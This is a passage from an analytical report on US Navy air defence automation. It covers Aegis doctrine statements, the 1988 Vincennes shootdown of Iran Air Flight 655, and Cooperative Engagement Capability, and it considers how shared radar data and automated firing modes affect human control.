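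The services also put people with very different levels of experience in charge. Galluch had 18 years of experience and had served on three other Aegis ships before taking command of the destroyer Ramage. In the first of the fatal Patriot shootdowns in 2003, a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training made the decision. Kahn and colleagues report that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and critics said that Patriot training relied on rote drills. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track, which they could do manually even when the system was automatic.

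Hawley, who led the Army's study of the Patriot accidents, thought daily practice was another advantage for the Navy. Aegis crews use their system constantly at sea and find out how well they are doing. Patriot crews mostly watched their screens, even when deployed, and trained in what he called a "sham environment".

Two facts soften this contrast. First, Kahn and colleagues note that both services also use rules of engagement and airspace orders written for a particular theater, so Patriot commanders could express local intentions in orders even if their crews could not write them into the software. Second, not every Aegis captain is as experienced as Galluch. Enos wrote that some cruiser captains arrive with little background in air defense, and an instructor at the school for prospective captains said its course concentrated on other subjects. Enos may have stressed the problem because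 he wanted the air defense job given to someone else, but the instructor's description of the course is hard to dismiss.

A harder problem for Scharre's argument is whether a captain can foresee every track that a rule will match. Testing with the weapons disabled helps, but less than it might seem. If a crew checks *n* friendly tracks and the rule matches none of them, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate of false matches is below about

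3 ÷ *n*

After 3,000 harmless tracks without a false match, the false-match rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, the rate that produced four friendly matches for each attacker in the earlier example. The crew would need about 30,000 such tracks to rule out a rate above one in 10,000.

A doctrine test predicts wartime performance only if aircraft behave the same way in war as they did during the test. They probably won't, since pilots may return low and fast with damaged equipment, or take off beside an enemy fighter. Scharre acknowledges that these tests show only how doctrine behaves in peacetime. "What nails you is the unexpected and the surprises," Hawley said. During a gun battle, the cruiser Vincennes met a mix of civilian and military traffic that routine operations had not prepared its crew for.

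Flexibility also creates work for the crew. Ten statements form 45 pairs, any of which might overlap unintentionally, and switching each statement on or off gives 1,024 possible combinations. Packages help because the crew can test a few combinations thoroughly. Montgomery, who interviewed Aegis operators, found that much of their distrust came from not understanding how the statements interact. Patriot's fixed rules were less suited to local conditions, but every crew used the same few modes, so a unit that found a fault could at least have warned the others.

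An Aegis captain also depends on engineers' choices, because a rule about speed and identity works only if the software forms the track correctly and attaches the right data to it. The Navy received its first destroyer with Baseline 10 software in June 2023 and began operational testing of the software in fiscal 2024, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office.

Scharre is right that Aegis gives a captain more say over the rules than a Patriot crew had, and the captain is more likely to know what the rules are for. But his argument is strongest when a rule's condition is narrow and the rule is active only briefly.

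### Software that advises the crew

The Navy is also trying to improve the information people have when they decide. Eckstein (2023), in *How the US Navy is creating the ‘nirvana of one combat system’*, reported that the Navy was developing decision aids for a planned Integrated Combat System. During the fighting in the Red Sea, much of the advice came from human experts, who studied data from each engagement and suggested new ways to configure the ships' systems, according to Eckstein (2024), in *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks*. The Navy also released small Aegis updates without waiting for the next major version.

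Iris, target-processing software from the company Rebellion, is a more direct aid. Defense One (2025) reported that the Navy had extended Rebellion's contract by 14 months to put Iris on two ships and test it at sea in 2026. Iris runs on top of a ship's existing equipment, and the company was asking sailors for advice as it adapted the software to Aegis.

Other tools affect what the crew sees before anyone considers a shot. Lockheed Martin says that Aegis now gets better with each mission at telling real threats from false alarms, and that such learning used to take weeks or months (*How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats*, 2026). The company has an interest in presenting Aegis favorably. If the claim is accurate, fewer false tracks will reach the crew and the doctrine statements.

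In July 2026 the Navy adopted a data and AI strategy that also created an AI War Council (DefenseScoop, 2026). Five Aegis destroyers are due to receive AI that detects vessels (Naval Today, *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech*, 2026). This AI could relieve a crew watching for small boats, but it would not determine whether a fast, low track is a missile or a returning jet. In September the Pentagon was still seeking AI to identify missile threats (Peck, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, 2026).

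Babick argues that AI on a destroyer has to work without a connection to shore and should show the crew the reasons for a recommendation and how confident it is. The article's examples include maintenance and damage control, but showing the reasons matters at least as much in air defense. If the software shows that it labeled a track hostile because of a missing IFF reply, the operator knows what to check.

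An adviser that cut the manual time from 50 seconds to 25 would give the crew three shots in 84 seconds instead of one, with a person still making each decision. But if operators accept every recommendation without checking, *b* falls to zero, and the ship runs the same risk of a wrong shot as in Auto-Special while firing only as fast as in Semi-Auto.

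## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending toward the ship, but the ship's computers had recorded it climbing steadily along an airline route and giving a civilian IFF reply.

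Those recordings are the best evidence in the case. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) used them to reconstruct the engagement almost second by second, including which buttons most of the operators pressed. But the consoles of the captain and the officers beside him did not record their actions.

### From takeoff to launch

The United States was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the American frigate Stark in May 1987, the United States revised its rules of engagement to stress that commanders did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. In late June 1988, Iran moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and American intelligence warned of an attack around July 4.

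On the morning of July 3, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser and the frigate Montgomery opened fire on the boats at 10:13, Iranian time. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, and flew toward the fight.

| Time | Range (nautical miles) | Altitude (feet) | Speed (knots) | Aboard the Vincennes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 | Not given | SPY-1 detects the airliner, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
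| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 | 303 | First radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | 334 | The identification supervisor reports a possible F-14; a shell jams in one of the ship's two main guns |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | 350 | The captain reports that he intends to fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | 360 | The captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | 371 | Late in this minute, the captain starts hearing that the aircraft is descending |
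| 10:24:00 | 12 | 12,370 | 380 | Five seconds later, the captain turns the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 10 | 12,950 | 385 | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 | 383 | It hits the airliner |

The captain, Will Rogers III, held fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. He thought he could not let it get much closer than 10 miles before deciding, because his missiles were less likely to hit inside that distance and an F-14 might be carrying Maverick missiles with a range of up to 13 miles. He had known about the track for less than four minutes and had spent most of that time on the gunboats. To keep the working gun pointed at them, the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information center.

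The crew sent five warnings on a military distress frequency, on which airliners were not expected to answer, and four on the international distress frequency. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy after takeoff to monitor it. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling.

### What the computers recorded and what the crew reported

| | Recorded data | Crew's reports |
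| --- | --- | --- |
| Altitude near launch | 12,950 feet and climbing | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF | Civilian mode, code 6760 | Military mode, code 1100, and civilian mode, code 6675 |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, about 3 miles from its center | Turning off the route to attack |

Observers on another frigate, the Sides, also saw the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code. But officials in Washington heard the Vincennes crew's version first. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially said the plane was diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

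The airliner passed through 7,800 feet on its way down, 33 seconds after the missile hit it. Fogarty concluded that one supervisor's memory of 7,800 feet came from that moment, and several others remembered the same figure. But this can't explain the reports the captain heard before firing.

In successive radio warnings, sailors in the same room correctly gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet.

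### Who took each step to fire

The Fogarty report does not name an engagement mode, and the Navy blacked out the first item in the list of doctrine settings. However, the button presses suggest that the system was in manual mode.

The anti-air warfare coordinator began the engagement sequence at about 20 miles but did not complete it. He pressed "engage" four times without first choosing a weapon, and each time the console displayed "select weapon". Meanwhile, the missile system supervisor pressed a button more than 20 times to request an illuminator, which the system would not assign without the coordinator's authorization.

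The captain turned the firing key at 10:24:05. Three seconds later the coordinator pressed the correct button, marked "Standard Missile". The supervisor then obtained an illuminator, asked the coordinator to confirm the order aloud and pressed "firing authorize" at 10:24:19. The first of two SM-2 missiles launched three seconds later.

Auto-Special would not have required any of these button presses. Auto SM is also unlikely, because in that mode the computer would have prepared much more of the engagement. Semi-Auto is harder to rule out, especially since the Navy may have arranged the modes differently in 1988, but there is no sign that the computer prepared the shot by itself. A Phalanx gun on the ship was in its own automatic mode, but its fire was on hold.

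At least three people therefore acted to launch the missiles, and the task force commander had approved the launch on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. None of them had independent information. The commander had no usable live data link, and the captain relied on his officers' reports. Requiring several people to act reduced the risk of an accidental launch but did little to prevent a deliberate one based on a mistake they all shared.

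### Altitude, IFF and track numbers

The captain mainly watched four large map screens, which could show an aircraft's course and speed but not its current altitude. To get the altitude, an operator had to select the track and read a number on a smaller display. That number did not show whether the aircraft was climbing, so the operator had to compare it with an earlier reading from memory. The airliner climbed 580 feet in the last 22 seconds before launch, so two readings taken ten seconds apart would have differed by only about 260 feet.

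The tactical information coordinator, who helped manage the ship's tracks, called out updates on a crowded voice circuit whenever there was a gap. Fogarty suggests that the coordinator may have given only the range, which others mistook for altitude, or may have confused the two numbers on his display. Either mistake would have been easy, because the range was falling from 13 to 10 miles while the altitude was about 12,000 or 13,000 feet.

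The crew wrongly matched a military IFF reply to the airliner. The reply appeared on a separate display, whose operator had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas. The area the display was querying did not move with the selected track, so it stayed near the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric ducting that day could have carried a parked aircraft's reply to the ship. Command and Decision, which matched replies to tracks automatically, never recorded a military reply from the airliner.

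A sailor also looked for the flight in the airline schedule but did not find it. The Naval History and Heritage Command attributes this partly to the dark room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure.

The evidence that a reused track number contributed to the mistake is weaker. The Vincennes first designated the airliner track 4474. The Sides had numbered it 4131, and the computers adopted that number about a minute after takeoff. At 10:21 the British destroyer Manchester used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. According to an account in Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, Rogers asked about 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots.

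The recordings support part of this story. An operator on the Vincennes selected the other aircraft for five seconds, when it was flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed the crew reported for the supposed F-14. But that track left the system before 10:23:45, about when the captain began hearing reports of a descent. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up caused by two aircraft having the same number at once. He did not address whether someone had used the airliner's old number, which could have led the crew to think, a little earlier, that the aircraft was faster and descending.

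### Stress, displays and the captain

The investigation mostly blamed human error under stress. Fogarty found that Aegis had "functioned as designed", and Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* described the leaked findings similarly. Navy medical experts thought the tactical information coordinator had fallen into "scenario fulfillment", unconsciously fitting new information to the attack he expected. He also considered the anti-air warfare coordinator weak and began to take the lead.

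Rogers had weakened a check on such errors when he reorganized the watch. He put his most trusted air defense officer beside him as an adviser who would also report by radio to the task force. That left the anti-air warfare coordinator's console to an officer who had not finished qualifying for it. The adviser could have read the altitude on his own console but relied on his colleagues, testifying, "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people."

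On July 3, the altitude measured by the ship's SPY-1 radar agreed with the altitude the airliner was transmitting, so a radar fault is not a plausible alternative explanation. The Los Angeles Times' *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster* reported that the radar had broken down earlier and that sailors repaired it on June 6.

The displays made the crew's mistakes hard to catch. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on information from Command and Decision. Crowe argued that better information would have made little difference, because even without the F-14 report the track would have remained "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

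This is hard to reconcile with what Rogers did at 20 miles. He already believed the aircraft was an F-14 and had permission to fire, yet he waited. Over the next minute and a half, the aircraft came closer and he heard that it was descending. The effects of those two changes can't be separated, but General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been "pivotal". A screen plainly showing "ascending" would have given Rogers a reason to question that report.

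Some analysts instead blamed an overly aggressive captain, according to the encyclopedia article *Iran Air Flight 655*. The gun battle offers some support for this view because the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during it, a finding deleted from the public version of Fogarty's report released in 1988. The rules allowed pursuit into those waters only after an attack and while the attackers remained an imminent threat. Fogarty found that the boats had kept approaching after the first shot, and judged that Rogers had followed the rules.

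Aggression is a less convincing explanation for the missile launch, because Rogers asked for his commander's agreement and let the aircraft come well inside the range at which he had said he would fire. Aggression may explain why he was fighting gunboats when the airliner appeared, and that fight left him dependent on other people's reports.

The captain of the Sides watched the same aircraft and judged it harmless based on its path, its lack of radar signals, previous flights and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, he thought it had not behaved like a combat aircraft. His judgment shows that the mistake was avoidable, though the aircraft was not heading for his ship, which was about 18 miles from the Vincennes.

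Crist censured one officer, but the Secretary of Defense withdrew the censure. Fogarty had found no negligence by anyone in the Navy.

### Would a doctrine statement have held fire?

Scharre argues that well-written doctrine would have held fire. This depends on whether the statement used the radar's measurements or the identity the crew had assigned. These invented Auto-Special statements apply to approaching aircraft within 20 miles:

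| The statement also requires | Result for Flight 655 |
| --- | --- |
| Altitude below 500 feet and speed above 450 knots | Holds fire |
| Identity "assumed enemy" or "hostile" | Fires at 20 miles, about a minute and a half before the crew did |
| No civilian IFF reply, and a position outside the airways | Holds fire |
| Descending flight and speed above 450 knots | Holds fire |

The first statement would suit sea-skimming missiles but would ignore most attacking aircraft. The third would spare airliners, but also any attacker imitating one. American commanders took that possibility seriously because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes and followed airline routes. The fourth is closest to what Rogers feared, but none of the ship's published statements tests whether a track is climbing or descending. Speed alone would not have distinguished the airliner from an F-14, since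 F-14s on patrol flew at 350 to 400 knots.

In the second statement, the crew's identification would have caused the shot. An operator labeled the airliner an enemy under a standing order that covered every track from Iran, and someone later entered the track as an F-14. The computer had not applied the enemy label, because the ship's identification doctrine did so only for tracks above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots.

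The other three statements would have stopped the computer from firing, but the crew were convinced that they faced an F-14 and could still have engaged it manually. Scharre's claim therefore holds if the captain had left the decision entirely to a carefully written rule, which few captains would have done with a suspected fighter approaching.

Even a simple doctrine statement may not work as its wording suggests. The Vincennes had one that was supposed to alert the crew to any inbound aircraft between 15 and 30 miles away. Flight 655 seems to have met that condition, but Fogarty found that no track triggered an alert, and he did not explain why.

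### Changes to displays and training

On August 19, 1988, the Secretary of Defense approved the investigation's recommendations, as modified by Crist and Crowe. Fogarty wanted the Navy to reconsider the large screens so crews could choose to show altitude, and to find a way to make the IFF query follow the selected track. Crowe proposed adding "ascending" or "descending" and keeping vital information together so a captain would not have to look back and forth between displays. These were instructions to study the design and did not commit the Navy to a particular new screen.

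Fogarty recommended exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners, transmitting civilian codes, close to simulated enemies. He also wanted a common fleet procedure for identifying aircraft in crowded skies and a review of how the Navy trained IFF operators. Crist ordered a correction to the guidance that had classified every track from Iran as an assumed enemy.

Fogarty also called for a study of stress on crews in ships like the Vincennes, and Crist suggested measuring its effects in simulated battles. In 1990 the Navy began a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which worked on displays and team training.

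## Firing on another ship's or aircraft's radar data

An Aegis ship's radar can't detect a missile flying 5 meters above the waves until it is 25 kilometers away, although the ship's interceptors can fly much farther. By the horizon formula given earlier, a radar 1,158 meters above the water can detect the same missile almost 150 kilometers away. A missile flying at 300 meters per second takes more than eight minutes to cover that distance, and one flying at 850 meters per second takes almost three.

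A second ship can help even if its radar is no higher than the first ship's. If it is 30 kilometers closer to the attacker, it detects the slower missile 55 kilometers from the first ship. The first ship then has about three minutes' warning instead of 84 seconds.

To fire on that warning, the first ship needs the other radar's data quickly, and the data must be precise enough to guide an interceptor. The Navy's system for this is Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC). The Applied Physics Laboratory conceived it in the early 1970s, and the Navy first tried a prototype at sea in 1990.

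### The limits of an ordinary data link

Navy ships began exchanging tracks in the early 1960s over the Link-11 radio network. One ship reported each aircraft's position, heading, speed, altitude and identity, and the others displayed the report. *History of BGAAWC/FACT* (Lee, Lundy and Krill, 2002) describes how badly this could work.

The first ship to detect an aircraft remained responsible for reporting it until that ship's track had dropped two levels on a seven-level quality scale and another ship's track was two levels better. The Navy had written this rule for rotating radars. After 1983, an Aegis ship might have a much better track but be unable to share it because another ship had detected the aircraft first. The Link-11 radio link also connected reliably only 61 percent of the time on average across 20 battle group operations. Sending the data over four radios at once later raised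 this to 97 percent.

In the 1980s, ships' navigation was also accurate only to within a few miles, and their rotating radars were often out of line with true north. If the north alignments of two radars differ by one degree, they place an aircraft 100 kilometers away at two points 1.7 kilometers apart. The computers may then open two tracks for one aircraft, which is dangerous if the aircraft is friendly and only one track identifies it as friendly.

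The remedy is gridlock, in which two units find aircraft they are both tracking and calculate the shift and rotation that line up their tracks. But until the units are aligned, it is hard to tell which tracks belong to the same aircraft. The laboratory's program for Link-11 first compared the whole pattern of tracks to get a rough alignment, then refined it using individual aircraft. It matched at least 98 percent of tracks correctly and made false matches less than 1 percent of the time. In a picture of 200 aircraft, a few could still appear twice.

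### One track from many radars

CEC units exchange the measured distance, bearing and elevation of each radar echo. Every ship or aircraft on the network has the same kind of processor, which aligns the measurements and combines them by the same method. As *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995) explains, each unit therefore independently calculates the same composite track. If one ship's radar loses the target, the ship continues to track it using the other units' measurements.

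The processor gives more weight to more accurate measurements. In a simplified form, with two measurements *x*₁ and *x*₂ whose typical errors are *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, the combined estimate is

*x* = (*x*₁ ÷ *σ*₁² + *x*₂ ÷ *σ*₂²) ÷ (1 ÷ *σ*₁² + 1 ÷ *σ*₂²)

Combining radar measurements helps most when the radars are in different places, because a radar measures distance better than direction. For example, a ship south of the target might measure its distance to within 30 meters but its east-west position only to within 200 meters. A ship east of the target measures that east-west position as a distance, to within 30 meters. Combining the two measurements reduces the east-west error to slightly under 30 meters, which gives the first ship a track accurate enough to aim with.

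This depends on a fast connection between units. Each unit has a small phased-array antenna that can point at only one other unit at a time. Atomic clocks keep the units synchronized to within microseconds, so they can each compute the same schedule of which unit transmits to which. If one connection fails, every unit revises its schedule in the same way and the data travels by another route.

### Who detects, who guides and who illuminates

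The methods of firing on remote data differ in how much of the engagement the firing ship can support with its own sensors. This table is for the SM-2, which needs a radar to illuminate the target near the end of the missile's flight.

| Method | Who detects the target first | Whose radar data guides the missile | Who illuminates the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cueing | Another unit, which tells the firing ship's radar where to look | The firing ship's | The firing ship |
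| Launch on remote | Another unit, whose data the ship uses to launch | The firing ship's, once its radar finds the target | The firing ship |
| Engage on remote | Another unit | The other unit's | The firing ship, which points its illuminator using the other unit's data |
| Forward pass | Another unit | The other unit's | The other unit |

In all four, the firing ship can send the steering commands itself, because its interceptor flies high enough to stay in contact. Some early forward pass designs had an aircraft send the commands instead.

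A ship engaging on remote can fire an SM-2 before the target comes into view, but the intercept must still happen within the ship's horizon because its illuminator needs a straight line to the target. If the illuminator needs eight seconds, as in the earlier example, the interceptor can meet the faster sea-skimmer about 18 kilometers away instead of 7. *Tactical Decision Aid for CEC Engage on Remote* (Duhon, 2002) describes software for positioning up to eight cruisers to take such shots at low-flying missiles.

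The Navy first engaged a target on remote data in June 1994 near Puerto Rico, when the cruiser Anzio fired using radar data from another cruiser, Cape St. George. The target was an easy one, a high-altitude drone, and the testers had stopped Anzio from using its own radar data. They then used sea-skimming drones protected by heavy jamming. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* reports that the missiles came close enough to destroy their targets "in almost all cases" but gives no count.

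### Mountain Top

Forward pass needed a radar and an illuminator high above the sea. The available equipment was too heavy for an aircraft, so for trials in January and February 1996 the Navy put it on a mountain on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. Zinger and Krill, in *Mountain Top*, describe the site as an abandoned NASA station 3,800 feet (1,158 meters) above the sea. It had an experimental search radar and a fire control radar from an older class of ship. The fire control radar also served as the illuminator. Another radar, lower down the mountain, helped align the site with the ship.

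The ship was the cruiser Lake Erie. Each target was a subsonic drone that flew 80 nautical miles (148 kilometers) out to sea, turned back and descended. The engagement then went as follows:

1. The search radar on the mountain detected the drone, and CEC sent its measurements to the ship.
2. The Aegis system on the ship ordered the engagement. CEC then automatically directed the fire control radar on the mountain to the drone.
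3. The ship launched an SM-2 and steered it using the mountain's data.
4. The fire control radar illuminated the drone, and the missile homed on the reflection.

The Navy tried this against three low-flying drones and intercepted all of them well beyond the ship's horizon. The first missile hit its drone directly, and the second damaged its target. On the third attempt, the fire control radar initially couldn't find the drone, because reflections from the sea were canceling its signal at that distance. CEC reported the failure to the ship. An operator ordered the engagement again after the drone had flown closer, and the missile intercepted it near the greatest range the engineers had thought possible.

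The engineers had also predicted that reflections from the sea could hide the target from the missile. The beam from an illuminator on a mountain strikes the sea at a steeper angle than the beam from one on a ship, so more of its energy reflects back to the missile. They changed the missile's receiver to filter out these reflections and tested it on an aircraft beforehand.

In a second set of trials, three cruisers made five successful SM-2 firings at higher-flying drones using remote data. In one trial, Anzio and Cape St. George fired at separate drones using Lake Erie's radar, and the missiles arrived almost simultaneously. In another, Anzio engaged two drones by itself. The Navy also simulated a "silent shooter", a ship that fires on data from other ships while keeping its own radar off so that an enemy can't detect it.

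Zinger and Krill worked for the laboratory that had invented CEC, but their account of the first three firings is convincing because the intercepts closely matched predictions made beforehand. The trials provided much less evidence of how the system would perform against a raid, since the ship faced one slow target at a time. A radar on a mountain is also easier to align with a ship's radar than one on an aircraft, whose position and heading keep changing.

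### Two cruisers that could not deploy

By 1998 the Navy had a more basic problem. It had spent $10 million upgrading the computers of the cruisers Hue City and Vicksburg, but the programs didn't work together properly and had limited ability to launch weapons. Route Fifty's *Bringing high tech to the seas proves a tough challenge* (1998) quotes Richard Price, an analyst at the General Accounting Office, which audits spending for Congress. The fault kept both ships from deploying with their battle group, and Price said that the Navy had called a meeting of admirals and told them, "Fix it." The Navy also delayed CEC's main operational test. (The article calls these the first ships with CEC, but Anzio and Cape St. George already had earlier versions.)

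The trouble affected more than two ships. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (2001), the Navy had introduced and upgraded its ships' combat systems at different times, and the systems' programs identified and managed tracks differently. Operators coped partly by shouting warnings to one another. In August 1998 the head of the Navy ordered that, before deploying, every battle group pass a test of how well its systems worked together.

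The Navy could not keep whole battle groups at sea for debugging, so it linked its shore laboratories over leased telephone lines to simulate a battle group. The U.S. Naval Institute (1999) describes the first trial, in which eight sites reproduced the combat systems of the carrier John F. Kennedy's group. Operators from the group said the picture was the clearest they had seen in a test. The trial did not include CEC, which the engineers planned to add in the next one.

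In the laboratories, the engineers could study software faults without weather distorting the results. They found mismatches between IFF systems, between data links, and between calculations that worked only with particular versions of the software. Fixing these was harder because individual programs generally had no requirement to work with the others. The Navy's budget plan for fiscal 2002 also gave the testing no money, though a partial reversal kept it going for air defense only.

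CEC itself recovered. In a February 2001 test with Hue City and Vicksburg, the two most powerful American jamming aircraft failed to disrupt the network or the ships' radars, according to the U.S. Department of Defense (2001). The operational test followed that spring, and the Pentagon approved full production of the shipboard equipment in April 2002.

The repair was less complete than that approval suggests. DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, from fiscal 2003, rated the system effective but found "no evidence" that the Navy would soon demonstrate fixes for most of its problems working with other systems. A year later, DOT&E reported that CEC's tracks were generally excellent but that the ordinary data links, which ships still used, degraded the picture on operators' screens. Correcting the older systems would have been too expensive.

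### SM-6 and aircraft as sensors

The SM-6 has a radar transmitter in its nose, so it doesn't need an illuminator on a mountain or an aircraft. It can still home on a target lit by a ship's illuminator, or find the target by itself using technology from the AMRAAM air-to-air missile, according to Army Recognition. The ship only has to steer the missile close enough for its seeker to take over.

How close the predicted position must be to the target's true position depends on the seeker's beam. Suppose the beam is 10 degrees wide and can detect the target from 10 kilometers. At that distance it covers a circle 1.75 kilometers across, so the prediction can be off by almost 900 meters. An incoming missile flying at 850 meters per second covers that distance in about a second. The computers can predict a straight path, but if the missile turns, even slightly old data may direct the seeker to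 the wrong place.

The Navy combined SM-6, CEC, the newer Aegis software and airborne radars in a project called Naval Integrated Fire Control–Counter Air. The cruiser Chancellorsville completed tests in August 2013, and the destroyer John Paul Jones carried out three more test engagements in 2014. The first of those three used targeting data from a system other than Aegis, according to Shephard Media's *Lockheed Martin details latest Aegis Combat System tests*.

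Chancellorsville also fired two SM-6s on data from the destroyer Sampson before its own radars had detected the targets. Raytheon's *US Navy Standard SM-6 Missiles Intercept Anti-Ship and Cruise Missile Targets* (2014) reports that the missiles intercepted two low-flying targets, one supersonic and one subsonic. Raytheon, which makes the missile, calls these engage-on-remote tests. If the cruiser's radar took over after launch, they would count as launch on remote under the definitions above.

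DOT&E judged that the 2014 demonstrations proved the basic capability but were not realistic. The targets did not represent modern threats, and the scenarios were not demanding enough to show that the system met the Navy's requirements.

Two more tests took place in September 2016. NAVSEA's *Navy Conducts First Live Fire NIFC-CA Test with F-35* (2016) describes one, on September 12, in which a Marine Corps F-35B detected a target and sent data on it to a ground station at a missile range in New Mexico. Desert Ship, a building that stands in for a ship, was connected to the station and fired an SM-6 that destroyed the target. The fighter needed no modification. Raytheon's *U.S. Navy links Standard Missile-6 with F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2016) describes the target as subsonic and at medium altitude, so the test showed that the connection worked but not that an F-35 could guide a shot at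 a sea-skimmer.

Ten days later, the cruiser Princeton made what was then the Navy's longest air defense intercept, using data from "a remote airborne sensor" (NAVSEA, *Navy Conducts Longest Range AAW Intercept from USS Princeton*, 2016). The sensor was probably an E-2D, a carrier-based radar plane with its own CEC equipment. An E-2D at 7,500 meters could detect a sea-skimming missile more than 360 kilometers away if the horizon were the only limit.

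### In service up to 2026

The Navy planned to deploy the first ships with the combination as part of the Theodore Roosevelt carrier group, according to Army Recognition. In 2015 it deployed the cruiser Normandy and the destroyer Benfold with the new Aegis software while testing was still under way, according to DOT&E. CEC is now on selected Aegis ships, and on carriers, amphibious ships and E-2 aircraft. A 2020 U.S. Navy budget document describes a smaller processor going to the whole fleet, the Army, the Marine Corps and foreign buyers.

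Tests from these years showed some of the same faults that gridlock and composite tracking were supposed to remove. In tests of the E-2D's version in 2012 and 2013, DOT&E found far more duplicate tracks than in earlier tests. In fiscal 2015, it found that track continuity and identification accuracy were below the Navy's goals. The next year, it recommended, among other things, finding out why some messages did not consistently reach every unit on the network. If a unit misses a message, its picture may no longer match those of the other units.

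The Navy probably fixed some of the problems. By fiscal 2019, DOT&E was reporting that the Navy had corrected some earlier deficiencies in the E-2D's equipment, but it judged that year's testing inadequate because the Navy had not followed the approved plan.

The most recent public evidence is from March 2025, when the cruiser Chosin and the destroyer Mustin tracked targets together over CEC. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* says the exercises revealed "performance issues of both Aegis and CEC" but does not describe them. The Navy expects to finish testing the Baseline 9 versions in fiscal 2027 and Baseline 10 in fiscal 2028. Ships in 2026 can fire on remote data, but there is no complete public assessment of how well they would do so during a large raid.

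### What sharing does to human control

Remote data gives a ship's crew more time to respond. In the earlier comparison of engagement modes, manual mode was too slow to stop the faster sea-skimmer. With a radar 1,158 meters above the ship and an interceptor that needs no illuminator, a crew that takes 45 seconds to fire can intercept the same missile about 49 kilometers away, which leaves just enough time for a second manual attempt. A ship with an aircraft overhead therefore needs Auto-Special less, at least against a few missiles.

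When a ship fires on another unit's radar data, its crew has less evidence of its own about the target. The ship's IFF equipment can't query a low-flying aircraft beyond the horizon, so the watchstanders rely on what other units have found. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* describes firing on remote data as "essentially transparent" to operators, meaning that they do almost nothing differently. The display shows which radars are contributing to a track only if someone selects that information, so a busy operator might not realize that the ship's own radar has never detected the target.

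It may also be unclear whose rules apply. In CEC, a designated control unit can enter identification and engagement doctrine for every unit on the network to apply identically. It can also activate a rule that recommends which ship should engage which target, but each ship still needs its own order or weapons doctrine before it fires.

The chain of rules described earlier, which leads to firing at a friendly jet with a broken transponder, could therefore involve three units. An E-2D detects the jet, a rule entered on the network's controlling cruiser labels it hostile, and a destroyer's Auto-Special statement triggers the shot. The destroyer's captain is responsible for the shot, although other units supplied both the track and the label. The Navy has not published its rules for using Auto-Special with remote tracks. A careful captain could require a person to approve those shots, and the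 delay would matter little because they usually come with more warning.

Sharing data makes some identification errors less likely. If each of three ships independently misses a friendly aircraft's IFF reply 10 percent of the time, all three miss it only once in 1,000 times. Combining the replies they receive therefore prevents most of the mistakes that come from bad reception. It doesn't help when a friendly jet's transponder is broken, because no ship receives a reply.

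When ships share one identification of an aircraft, they can also lose disagreements that might reveal an error. Suppose that three ships identify aircraft independently and each wrongly labels 1 percent of friendly aircraft as hostile. At least two of them will mislabel the same friendly aircraft about three times in 10,000. If all three accept one ship's label, they will all mislabel 1 percent of friendly aircraft, and their agreement is no longer evidence that the label is right.

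The 1988 shootdown shows both effects. Sharing would have added the frigate Sides's correct IFF reading to the track, but the computers on the Vincennes already had a correct reading, and the crew's spoken reports were still wrong. An "assumed enemy" label shared from the Vincennes would also have appeared on the Sides, whose captain had judged the aircraft harmless.

Automatic identification can still be more accurate than a hurried person. Lee and colleagues describe an early test of the system that became the basis for CEC's identification rules. The officer in charge of the watch on the carrier Forrestal arranged for five aircraft to approach as attackers. The computer labeled four of the approaching tracks hostile and a fifth unknown. The fifth was an airliner that had flown into the group, but its label looked like a mistake because the last attacker was late. The computer also identified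 that attacker correctly when it arrived.

The same system let an operator override any label, because a person talking to a pilot by radio may know something that no sensor has recorded. On a network, the correction must also reach the ship about to fire. Messages that fail to reach every unit therefore endanger friendly aircraft. Network problems were among the failures before the Gettysburg shot down a Navy fighter in December 2024.

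## Operation Burnt Frost: a missile against a satellite, 2008

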